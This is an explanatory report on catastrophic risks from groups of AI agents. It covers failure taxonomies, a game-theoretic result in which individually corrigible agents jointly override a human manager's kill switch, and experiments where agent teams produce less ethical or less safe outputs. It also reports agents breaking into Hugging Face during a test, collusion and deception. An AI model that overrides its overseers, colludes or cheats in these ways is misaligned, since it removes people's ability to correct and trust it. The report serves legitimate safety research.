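# Catastrophic risks from general-purpose AI deployed in multi-agent systems

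## Agents, groups of agents and what counts as a catastrophe

A multi-agent system is a set of two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to interact. The agents this report covers run on general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are examples. Companies first sold such models as chatbots, which answer one person at a time. They now also sell them as agents, which write software, search the web, send messages and make purchases with little human direction, and come across other agents as they do so. Some AI safety researchers think that a group of agents could cause a catastrophe even if each agent looks safe when tested alone.

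### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Australian government funded, describes two layers of software that developers wrap around the model. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness carries it out (for example, by running a command or opening a web page), and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. The scaffold supplies tools and often a memory. Reid and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it has this loop, because the loop lets it try something, detect that it failed and try something else. They add that words like "plan" and "negotiate" describe an agent's outputs and imply nothing about humanlike understanding.

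The AI Village, a public experiment run by the research initiative AI Digest, is a clear example of the loop. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* says each session starts with a prompt containing the agent's name, its goal, its tools, the recent chat and its memory file. The model reasons about what to do, takes one action, such as a click or a message, and then repeats the process. After 40 actions, it has to choose what to add to the memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary, so an agent that has run for weeks works largely from summaries of its own summaries.

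### Four ways that agents come together

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When one principal has a large task, an agent called an orchestrator usually divides it among subagents. Reid and colleagues found this pattern in commercial coding agents, which start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. If a programmer asked for a new checkout page, the orchestrator might give the database to one subagent, the form to another and the tests to a third. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *When your AI system has a crew of agents on board* explains that this design gives people a single point of control, but that the orchestrator's mistakes reach every subagent and the subagents generally can't see the whole task.

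Agents can also work as a team of peers. The AI Village began with four agents running two hours a day and has grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day. Each has its own virtual computer, and they coordinate by group chat, email and Google Docs. A large group of this kind, with no fixed hierarchy, is called a swarm.

Interacting agents can also have different principals. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' agents are starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. Suppose a shopper sends OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to get a refund, and the shop responds with its own agent. The two agents bargain over money, and neither principal can inspect or correct the other's agent.

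Finally, agents may share an environment without anyone having planned it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two simple pricing bots on Amazon that offered a biology textbook for $24 million in 2011. Michael Eisen, the biologist who spotted the listing, worked out that one seller's bot set its price at about 0.998 times the other's, while the other bot set its own at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round multiplied both prices by roughly 1.27, and at that rate a $100 book passes $24 million after about 52 rounds. Each rule was reasonable enough for a seller who assumed that the competitor's price would not change. Reid and colleagues describe a present-day office equivalent, in which assistants working for different employees interact through the same calendars, documents and code.

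### How agents connect, and how many do

An agent needs a common format to reach anything outside its own software. For tools, the main one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. The owner of a tool runs a server that lists what the tool does and what inputs it takes, and the model picks from the list. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) draws on 177,000 such tools. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from April 2025, connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills, and other agents send it tasks. Several rival protocols handle payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol attaches a signed record of what the buyer authorised, OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol lets an agent complete a purchase from a shop, and Coinbase's x402 lets software pay for a single web request. As recently as February 2025, Hammond and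 colleagues wrote that it was unclear how advanced agents would communicate. A common format does not guarantee that the tool or agent at the other end is trustworthy.

Estimates of how many organisations run groups of agents vary widely. KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026), a survey of companies in 20 countries, found 32% deploying and scaling agents and a further 27% orchestrating several agents across the business. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q1 2026* (2026), which covers the United States in the same quarter, found 54% of organisations deploying agents but only about 15% orchestrating them or developing multi-agent systems. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, judged that designed coordination between agents "is rare" outside coding. Their sample is small and selective,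 but they looked at what the agents do, whereas a manager answering a survey may well tick "orchestrating" because the company has several agents that never communicate. The lower figures are therefore probably more accurate for designed groups.

Single agents are spreading quickly, at least in big companies. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that the share of organisations with revenues of $1 billion or more that were scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. This matters for groups too, because agents that share an environment can form a group without anyone designing it. There may also be no single system that tracks them all, since *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the median enterprise runs three orchestration platforms at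 once. Most deployers do restrict their agents. In a survey cited in *How are AI agents used?*, 68% did so, typically allowing ten steps or fewer before a human steps in.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Agents often make up answers, lose track of long tasks and express unfounded confidence, and a group of agents can do so for longer. These failures are ordinary unreliability, and calling them catastrophic would make the word meaningless. Bengio and colleagues class both unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions, but treat them separately. In loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

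A usable definition of catastrophe requires that the harm be very large, that it reach many people who had no part in the decision to run the agents, and that a substantial part of it be irreversible. California's 2025 law on frontier AI treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. That threshold will serve as the minimum scale here, though it is far below the human extinction that some writers have in mind.

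The first case is a failed software project, in which a team of agents works for months and delivers a product that nobody can use. The AI Village has produced a small example. Agents there were asked to think up tasks for human helpers, and within five minutes they had expanded a scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, sensor readings and dashboards, which collapsed because it was too elaborate. A company could lose a lot of money this way, but the loss falls mainly on the company that took the risk, and it can start again. Even a billion-dollar write-off would not be spread widely enough to count as a catastrophe.

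A day-long payment outage is harder to classify. If cards stop working across a country, the harm is large and affects millions of people who never chose to rely on an agent. But most of the delayed payments go through once the banks restore service, so people can undo most of the harm, and the outage is a serious accident rather than a catastrophe. It could become a catastrophe if it lasted for weeks, set off a run on the banks or kept people from buying medicine. The classification here depends more on what relies on the failed system, and how long the system is down, than on how many agents failed.

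Suppose that agents spread through hospital networks and disable equipment and records, and nobody can stop them, including whoever launched them. Patients die as a result. Repairing the systems later cannot reverse those deaths, and the attack meets the definition if it affects enough hospitals for long enough. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, which did not involve AI agents, disrupted at least 34% of England's hospital trusts, according to Britain's National Audit Office, before a researcher accidentally found an off switch in its code. WannaCry fell short of a catastrophe largely because it was stopped. Agents that changed their methods as defenders responded might have no such switch, and the harm would then have no obvious upper limit.

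The definition concerns outcomes, so an event can be alarming without being a catastrophe. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under this definition, the break-in counts as a warning rather than a catastrophe.

### The taxonomy of Hammond and colleagues

Hammond and colleagues sort failures in groups of agents by the agents' incentives, asking whether we want the agents to cooperate and how far their goals overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses this taxonomy.

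Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act well together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, for any outcome in which at least one agent could have been better off without making any other agent worse off. This includes overfishing a lake as well as war. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, for instance between sellers who should compete, or between an agent and the agent meant to monitor it.

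To show miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on different driving conventions. One learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment shows that two agents can block the road even when each follows a sound rule. It doesn't show how often such conflicts arise, because the researchers deliberately created this one.

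Better models should reduce miscoordination, since agents that communicate well can settle on one convention. Hammond and colleagues don't expect the same improvement for conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may worsen. An agent that is better at getting what its principal wants is also better at getting it at other people's expense. This is a reason for anyone concerned with catastrophe to worry more about conflict and collusion than about miscoordination.

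The taxonomy then lists seven risk factors, which can lead to any of the three failures:

- Information asymmetries arise when one agent has information that another lacks, which can prevent a fair deal or make deception pay.
- Network effects are large changes in a whole group that follow from small changes in its members or in the links between them.
- Selection pressures favour whatever traits win in training or in the market, and these may include aggression and deceit.
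- Destabilising dynamics occur when agents keep adapting to one another and end up in a runaway loop, like the two bots on Amazon.
- Problems of commitment and trust cut both ways, because agents that can't make believable promises miss good deals, while agents that can are also able to make believable threats.
- Emergent agency means that a group has a goal or an ability that none of its members has.
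- Multi-agent security covers the new methods and new targets that attackers gain when many agents are connected.

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that their seven factors overlap and may be incomplete. They exclude any risk that could arise in much the same way with a single AI system, including the problem of getting one agent to do what its principal wants. They mostly set aside the benefits of multi-agent systems and do not estimate how likely each failure is. They chose examples at "a more modest scale" than the catastrophes that other writers describe, and they had no case study for emergent agency.

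Sorting failures by incentives leaves a further gap. Suppose one agent misreads a number, a second copies it and a third acts on it. The agents had no conflicting goals and did not collude, and "miscoordination" hardly describes them, since they passed the work along exactly as planned. Hammond and colleagues recognise this and cover such failures under risk factors. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) instead puts cascading failures and information leaks at the same level as collusion. Reid and colleagues sort by who is in charge: one organisation that governs every agent, several organisations under agreed rules, or nobody. Their scheme explains less about why agents fail, but it shows who could intervene, which may be more urgent to know when an attack is spreading from hospital to hospital.

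## Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

The worry about groups of agents, as distinct from the agents in them, comes down to a short argument:

1. Developers mostly test agents one at a time.
2. A group can lack a safety property that each of its members has.
3. Companies deploy agents in groups.
4. So every agent can pass its tests while the deployed system is unsafe.

Someone could accept that safe agents can form an unsafe group and still think that this happens rarely, or that the harm stays far below a catastrophe.

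There is good evidence that developers test agents one at a time. They report their tests of a new model in its system card. According to Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the only multi-agent tests in system cards by August 2026 were Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents compete to make money, and some basic capability tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It is also fairly clear that companies deploy agents in groups, at least for coding, and agents elsewhere can form a group just by sharing an environment.

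The claim about missing properties is the disputable step in the argument. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* makes the stronger claim that nobody can predict collusion or cascading failures from tests of single agents. But the survey's experiment, which ran twelve models through four benchmarks, included no benchmark for multi-agent risks, so the stronger claim needs support from elsewhere.

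### What it means for a property to compose

A safety property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it. A single group that lacks the property even though all its members have it proves that the property does not compose.

Suppose that twelve agents order blood for twelve hospitals from a shared reserve of 1,000 units, and that each may draw at most 10% of it. After a large accident, each agent orders 100 units. Every agent has obeyed its limit, but together they have ordered 1,200 units, so the last two hospitals get nothing. An evaluator who tested one of these agents would see it take 100 units and leave 900. A longer test would not reveal the problem, because a 10% limit guarantees enough blood for at most ten agents.

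Lowering the limit to one twelfth of the reserve works for up to twelve agents, but with a thirteenth, total demand can reach 108% of the reserve. A safe limit therefore depends on how many agents will share the reserve, which the developer of a single agent usually doesn't know.

Some properties of individual agents carry over to the group. If no agent ever writes to the payroll database, the group never does either. Bans on a single recognisable action generally carry over in this way. Limits on a total don't, because agents that each stay under the limit can exceed it together. Neither do duties that any member could leave to another, such as checking that the finished product works.

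A group of safe agents can be unsafe without emergent behaviour, which *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of its parts. The empty blood reserve doesn't meet that definition. Anyone who knew the limit and the number of agents could have predicted it by multiplying the two, but the argument only requires that nobody did.

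### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. This is perhaps the most important property to get right, because it gives people a second chance when other safeguards fail. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that agents that are each corrigible on their own can form a group that is not.

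One analysis starts from the off-switch game, a model of one agent and one human that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The agent can act at once, wait for the human's approval or switch itself off. Acting has some value *u*, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows *u* and the agent doesn't, so waiting is useful because the human will probably block a harmful action. But the human makes mistakes and sometimes blocks a good one. The parameter β measures how error-prone the human is. At β = 1, the human approves an action with *u* = 1 only about 73% of the time.

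An agent counts as corrigible if waiting has at least as high an expected value as acting or switching off. If the agent's belief about *u* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the agent is corrigible exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. It defers when its uncertainty about the action is large enough relative to the good or harm it expects. For example, with σ = 1 and β = 1, it defers when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

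Now suppose that a firm has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and one marketing manager with a kill switch that the agents are able to override. If both campaigns run, they share a budget and the firm gets 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a variance of 1. These are the first agent's expected payoffs:

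| First agent's choice | Second agent launches | Second agent asks the manager | Second agent scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Ask the manager | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

The first agent's best choice is to launch, except in the last column, where it is effectively alone and does best to ask. If the first agent launches, the second does best to launch too. Both agents overriding the manager is therefore the only stable outcome (a pure Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent gains by changing only its own choice).

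The reason is that if the first agent asks, the manager can choose to run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. Once the second agent launches, the first agent considers the difference its own campaign makes, which is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂ − *u*₂, or 0.4*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₂. Under its beliefs, this difference has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of only 0.32, so the highest mean at which it would still defer falls from 0.5 to 0.16. Because 0.384 is above this new limit, the agent no longer waits for the manager.

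Agrawal and colleagues also proved that corrigibility composes for any number of agents if the value of two actions together is *u*₁ + *u*₂, because each agent then makes the same difference whatever the other does. But a small departure from this sum can break the guarantee. For example, if running both campaigns brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign now expects to add 0.55, over the 0.5 limit.

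When values don't simply add up, a group is no longer guaranteed to be corrigible, but it still can be. The paper's own plots include ranges of beliefs for which both agents wait, so its conclusion that incorrigible groups are "the norm" is too strong. Its definition also counts an agent as incorrigible if it would rather switch itself off than wait. That is hardly dangerous, and it accounts for some of the plotted failures.

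The result also depends on its assumptions. Two agents with one overseer choose simultaneously, can't communicate, know each other's beliefs and never revise their own. If they could talk, they might agree to wait. The overseer must also be capable of mistakes, because if the overseer always chose the best option, waiting would never be worse than acting. The advertising agents were only just corrigible to begin with, at 0.49 against 0.48.

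An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has an example with a wider margin, in which two countries' agents respond to a cyber threat. Alone, each agent gets 5 from waiting and 4 from acting. Together, they get 6 each if both wait and 3 each if both act. Both outcomes are stable. When both are acting, an agent that switches to waiting gets only 2. The danger is that each agent will act because it expects the other to. The payoffs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real crisis.

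The advertising example shows that a group can become incorrigible without any conflict of goals. The two agents and the manager all receive the same payoff and differ only in their beliefs. The example shows only that this is possible, since nobody has shown that language models weigh expected payoffs in this way.

The off-switch game also leaves out part of what corrigibility originally meant. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites a 2015 definition on which a corrigible agent must also pass a shutdown on to any subsystems it creates. The game has no subagents, so it can't show whether an orchestrator that stops when told to would also stop the workers it has started.

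### Organisations of agents that do worse than one agent

Experiments have found that a group of language-model agents can be less aligned than a single agent. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with an organisation of agents running on the same model, using 12 tasks. Two were programming tasks. The other ten asked for a consulting proposal, each based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. One of these, about a regional bank that wants to raise its profits, was based on the case of Countrywide, a lender that had raised its profits by discriminating against borrowers. A grader model scored the proposals from 1 to 7 against the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, so the ethics scores measure how well a proposal follows the developer's own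 standard.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on business value, but the single agent scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, partly because it refused more jobs and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. For a request to sell more painkillers, the single agent scored 5.16 and the organisation 3.42. Human raters, who didn't know which system had written a proposal, also scored the single agent higher on ethics, giving it 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the organisations 0.38.

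Shen and colleagues then read the transcripts to find out why. Agents given a narrow part of the job, such as financial projections, completed it without considering ethics, whereas a single agent saw the whole problem and always considered ethics. Some agents in the organisations objected by email. The others ignored them and then left them off later emails, so the final proposal came mostly from agents that had not objected.

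Diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, measured a similar tendency in agents. They asked either one agent or a team of a manager and eight coders to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even if everyone else was discharged, the average would be $1,445 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the experiment measured which one the agents gave up.

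In a second task, a news recommender had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones. The researchers ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times. The table shows how many percentage points the team's safety score fell below the single agent's, with the least capable model first.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Misinformation kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
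| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

To test the explanation, the researchers had another model read every transcript and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients and tried to fix it. Across all five models, the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task was 24 points. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced it to 4 points, so they account for 84% of the gap. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program also closed much of the gap, which supports the explanation.

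The evidence is weaker than the 84% suggests. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team structures at random but only observed the testing and fixing, so they can't be sure those behaviours caused the difference. On the news recommender, the same adjustment explained 16% of the gap, and the effect was not statistically significant. Something else must have lowered the teams' scores there.

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for a much wider range of failures. They built small simulations of 15 failures, including price collusion, and usually ran each simulation only a handful of times. Some of the results are dramatic, but few clearly show individually safe agents forming an unsafe group.

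In one experiment on ambiguous requests, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, asked for clarification in every trial when it worked alone. In a pipeline of agents that booked travel or placed trades, it never asked, across four scenarios with three trials each. In one case, it picked one of the many places called Springfield and went ahead. The experiment can't show whether working in a group caused this difference, because the first agent in the pipeline also had instructions to produce an itinerary, while the model working alone had no assigned role. Those instructions might have stopped it from asking even without other agents.

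In a medical simulation, a pipeline of five agents chose the wrong treatment in 10 of 10 runs when the prompts described one agent, a senior clinician, as highly experienced, and in no runs without that description. But the researchers had written the clinician's bias into its prompt, so one member of the group was unsafe from the start. In another case, an agent that passed map information to a partner gave false values in 72 of 128 reports. It needed a partner to deceive, but this group also had a member that was itself unsafe.

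In a better example, Huang and colleagues gave three agents five rounds to claim all three steps of a project. When two of the steps paid badly, the agents left at least one step unclaimed in all three runs, although they knew the project would then fail. Each agent could safely have declined a bad step if another had taken it. The outcome is not very surprising, since the agents had been told to seek reward, but no single agent's choice was enough to explain it.

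### The objection that groups only amplify known risks

A sceptic might say that groups of agents only make existing risks bigger. On this view, an agent that cheats in a group would probably have cheated alone, so developers should concentrate on stopping single agents from cheating.

The sceptic is partly right that agents in an unsafe group may already have been unsafe on their own. Anderson accepts part of this argument in the case of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. An agent was unlikely to find the others' hidden message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged misbehaviour that had begun without it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also fits this explanation, since its proposals in Shen and colleagues' experiments scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in an organisation.

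The objection does not hold in general, though, because sometimes there is no misbehaviour to amplify. None of the twelve hospital agents took more than its limit. Each advertising agent would have deferred to the manager if it had been alone. The coders on the sepsis team tended to keep to the parts the manager had given them, as developers train agents to do. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that an agent that acted outside its assignment whenever it saw fit could also be unsafe.

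Even when a group only amplifies a known risk, single-agent tests don't show by how much. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one run in 1,000 when it works alone and one in ten when it works with others. An evaluator who had only the first figure might reasonably approve the agent, and would have to test the group to get the second.

### The objection that better agents would be enough

Aligning each agent better may solve only part of the problem. Shen and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiments with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. With scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the ethics gap between the organisation and a single agent shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.14 on the news recommender.

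They take the recommender result as evidence that better alignment of single agents doesn't reliably carry over to groups. But the single agent and the organisation both improved by 0.21 on that task, so the Opus 4.5 organisation did better than Opus 4.1 alone. Their estimates imply that it did at least as well as Opus 4.1 alone on the other tasks too. For catastrophic risk, how safe the group is matters more than how far it trails a single agent, and the better model made the group safer on every task.

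Srinivasan and colleagues tested later models on a very similar sepsis task and got different results from Shen's, with a gap of 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 59 for Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested. Part of the difference may come from the design of the teams. Shen's coders approved one another's work, while Srinivasan's had no contact with one another in the basic set-up. Yet adding reviewers to Srinivasan's teams did not reliably close the gap. On the news recommender task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a developer who had tested only that task would have had no warning of the 59-point gap on the sepsis task.

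We can't tell from these results what better alignment alone would achieve, because the five models also differ in capability. The models also all come from one developer. Shen and colleagues mostly found no gap in the two OpenAI models they tried, but this isn't very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly even alone and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

Alignment also can't make up for missing information about what other agents are doing. An agent that cares about every patient in all twelve hospitals still can't protect the blood reserve unless it knows what the other eleven are ordering. If we define a well-aligned agent as one that always finds this out and adjusts its order, the objection becomes true by definition. But testing that agent alone would not be enough to certify it as safe, because its safety would depend on how it acted when the others were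 present.

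## Errors that pass along a chain, and errors that strike all agents at once

A group of agents can also fail through ordinary mistakes, in two ways that are easy to confuse. In a cascade, one failure causes the next. In a correlated failure, many agents fail from a shared cause, such as the same underlying model.

Suppose an agent in a hospital records a child's weight as 40 kilograms when it is 40 pounds. A second agent calculates a dose from that weight, and a third orders the drug. This is a cascade, and correcting the first agent would have prevented the other two errors. Now suppose a drug company redesigns a label, and agents in fifty hospitals, all running on the same model, misread it on the same morning. This is a correlated failure, and correcting one agent would leave the other forty-nine wrong.

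A remedy for one kind of error can be useless against the other. If the fifty hospitals cut every connection between their agents, errors could no longer spread from one hospital to the next, but all fifty agents would still misread the label. Real failures can combine both kinds, as the 2010 stock market crash did.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step goes right 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In general, a task of *t* steps succeeds with probability *p*ᵗ, where *p* is the reliability of one step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to show that the chance of success falls to a given level *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. It falls to a half after about 69 steps at 99% reliability, and after about 693 at 99.9%.

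A check after every step can therefore greatly improve the chance of success. If it catches nine errors in ten, and the agent repairs whatever the check catches, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of completing all 100 steps rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. But a checker that runs on the same model as the agent may overlook the same errors. If it catches only half of the agent's errors, the chance of success is about 61%.

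Sinha and colleagues point out that the formula assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of going right and that the agent never recovers from an error. Without these assumptions, we can infer very little about the whole task from the reliability of each step. Suppose that one run in 100 starts from a misunderstanding that ruins every step, and that the other 99 are flawless. Each step then goes right 99% of the time, and so does the whole task. If every run of 100 steps instead contains exactly one error, in a random place, each step still goes right 99% of the time, but no run succeeds.

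*LEAD* (2026), a paper on long reasoning tasks, found that errors cluster on a few hard steps. If 98 of a task's 100 steps never fail and the other two each fail independently half the time, the average step is 99% reliable, but the task succeeds only 25% of the time. A developer should check the two hard steps carefully and could leave the other 98 unchecked.

An early error can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. The researchers then edited the record of the models' earlier answers, changing the number of errors but keeping the length the same. The more errors the record contained, the worse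 the models did at turn 100. Using a larger model didn't help.

Models that reason before answering did not have this problem, and one of them, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps. Agents now commonly run on such models, so this source of compounding errors may matter less than it did. But the experiment had a model read its own arithmetic, whereas an agent that receives a confident report from another agent may have no way to recalculate the results.

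Recovering from errors raises the chance of success. Reid and colleagues note that in software engineering a program can often check the output, so errors surface quickly, whereas in law or long-term planning there may be no such check and early errors affect every later step. The 37% figure is therefore probably too low for a coding task with good tests, but it could be about right or too high for a task that nobody can check until the end.

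### How an error spreads between agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false statement in groups of agents and tracked how many came to rely on it. They did not count agents that mentioned the statement only to reject it. The experiment concerned the spread of a factual error, but agents can also copy one another's bad behaviour.

They model the spread of an error like that of an infectious disease. In each round, an agent that reads the output of an agent holding the error adopts the error with probability β, and an agent that already holds it drops it with probability δ. An error that few agents hold becomes more common at first if βρ is larger than δ, where ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how densely the agents are connected. In a group of five agents that all read one another's output, ρ is 4.

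Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 for a group of peers and δ at only 0.025. With five agents, βρ would be 1.48, about 60 times δ. The error was more likely to pass along any single link in a chain (β = 0.92) or in a group with a central hub (β = 0.67) than among peers. But peers have more links, so by the end 98% of them still relied on the false statement, compared with 92% of the agents in a chain and 100% of those around a hub.

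The low value of δ is the more worrying result. Agents almost never dropped the error once they had accepted it, so the group had little chance of correcting itself later. The growth condition is less useful because ρ is zero in a strictly one-way chain, so the condition never predicts growth there, even though an error at the start can reach the end. Because the researchers planted the errors, the experiment can't show how often agents produce such errors themselves.

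Agents later in a chain don't always catch earlier mistakes. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of why multi-agent systems fail, sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: faults in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of results, which includes these missed mistakes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that fits the last group. Its later stages settled on a confident probability without verifying that the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence. Adding more review does not always help, because in another case the agents criticised one another's work and the criticism suppressed a correct minority view.

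The MAST failure taxonomy came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, so it doesn't cover every group of agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compared it with failures among agents that act for different principals. Some failures in MAST, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own records. Other failures appear only when agents have separate principals or private information.

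### Whether the structure of a team contains errors

The most systematic comparison of team structures, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, software engineering and a planning game based on Minecraft. In the first kind of team, agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In the second, peers debate until they agree. In the third, an orchestrator checks what its subagents send back. The fourth is a hybrid that also has an orchestrator but lets the subagents talk to one another.

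The table shows averages across the benchmarks. The last column is each team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, calculated from the success rates.

| Structure | Error amplification in the transcripts | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Peers | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
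| Orchestrator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The amplification factor of 17.2 estimates how much extra work comes from failures of coordination, using the text that the agents generate. It does not mean that a team makes 17 times as many mistakes. The independent agents never exchange messages, so they can't pass errors to one another, and the factor therefore doesn't measure a cascade between agents. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency, the factor did not significantly predict success.

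The differences in results are much smaller. Kim and colleagues report that the teams failed roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent, and the average success rates in the table imply slightly lower ratios. Only the independent agents did clearly worse.

The study does contain some evidence that agents pass errors on. Kim and colleagues counted cases of "numerical drift", in which small rounding or conversion mistakes accumulate until a result is more than 5% out. The rate was 21% to 24% for single agents, 18% for teams of peers and teams with an orchestrator, and 26% for hybrid teams, where rounding errors spread. With an orchestrator, agents also forgot earlier information less often, at a rate of 8%. A central check seems to help, but letting agents also talk to each other directly can undo part of the benefit.

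The type of task mattered more than any of this. On financial analysis, where agents can research revenue and costs separately, teams with an orchestrator solved 63% of tasks and single agents solved 35%. In the planning game, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, which solved 57% of tasks, while independent agents solved 17%. Some of that drop may come from dividing a fixed computing budget among each team's members rather than from spreading errors.

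### When one cause makes many agents fail

People usually protect a system against an unreliable part by adding a spare. Suppose three agents each check a payment for fraud. Each misses 1% of frauds, and a fraud gets through only if all three miss it. If their failures are independent, one fraud in a million gets through (0.01³).

Reliability engineers use a common-cause model to allow for spares failing together. The model splits each agent's failures into those that are its own and those that hit every agent at once. If a tenth of the failures are shared, the three agents have a 0.1% chance of failing together from the shared cause. Each also has a 0.9% chance of failing separately, but all three do so in fewer than one in a million frauds. The total chance of joint failure is therefore almost exactly 0.1%, about a thousand times what it would be if all the failures were independent.

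If a tenth of failures are shared, the risk stays at about one in a thousand, however many agents the bank adds. A fourth agent would reduce the risk from one in a million to one in 100 million if all failures were independent.

Redundancy is still worth having. If the bank follows the majority of the three agents, it errs only when at least two of them do. That happens about once in 3,400 frauds if failures are independent and once in 800 if a tenth of them are shared, compared with once in 100 for a single agent.

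The model matters most for catastrophic risk when there are many agents. Imagine 1,000 agents that each make one important decision a day and get 1% of them wrong. On average, ten agents fail each day, whether or not any failures are shared. If failures are independent, the number stays close to ten, and a day with 100 failures would almost never happen. If all agents share a tenth of their failures, a typical day has nine failures, and about once every three years all 1,000 agents fail on the same day. Someone who monitored only the average error rate would see no difference between the two populations.

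### Four experiments by Anthropic

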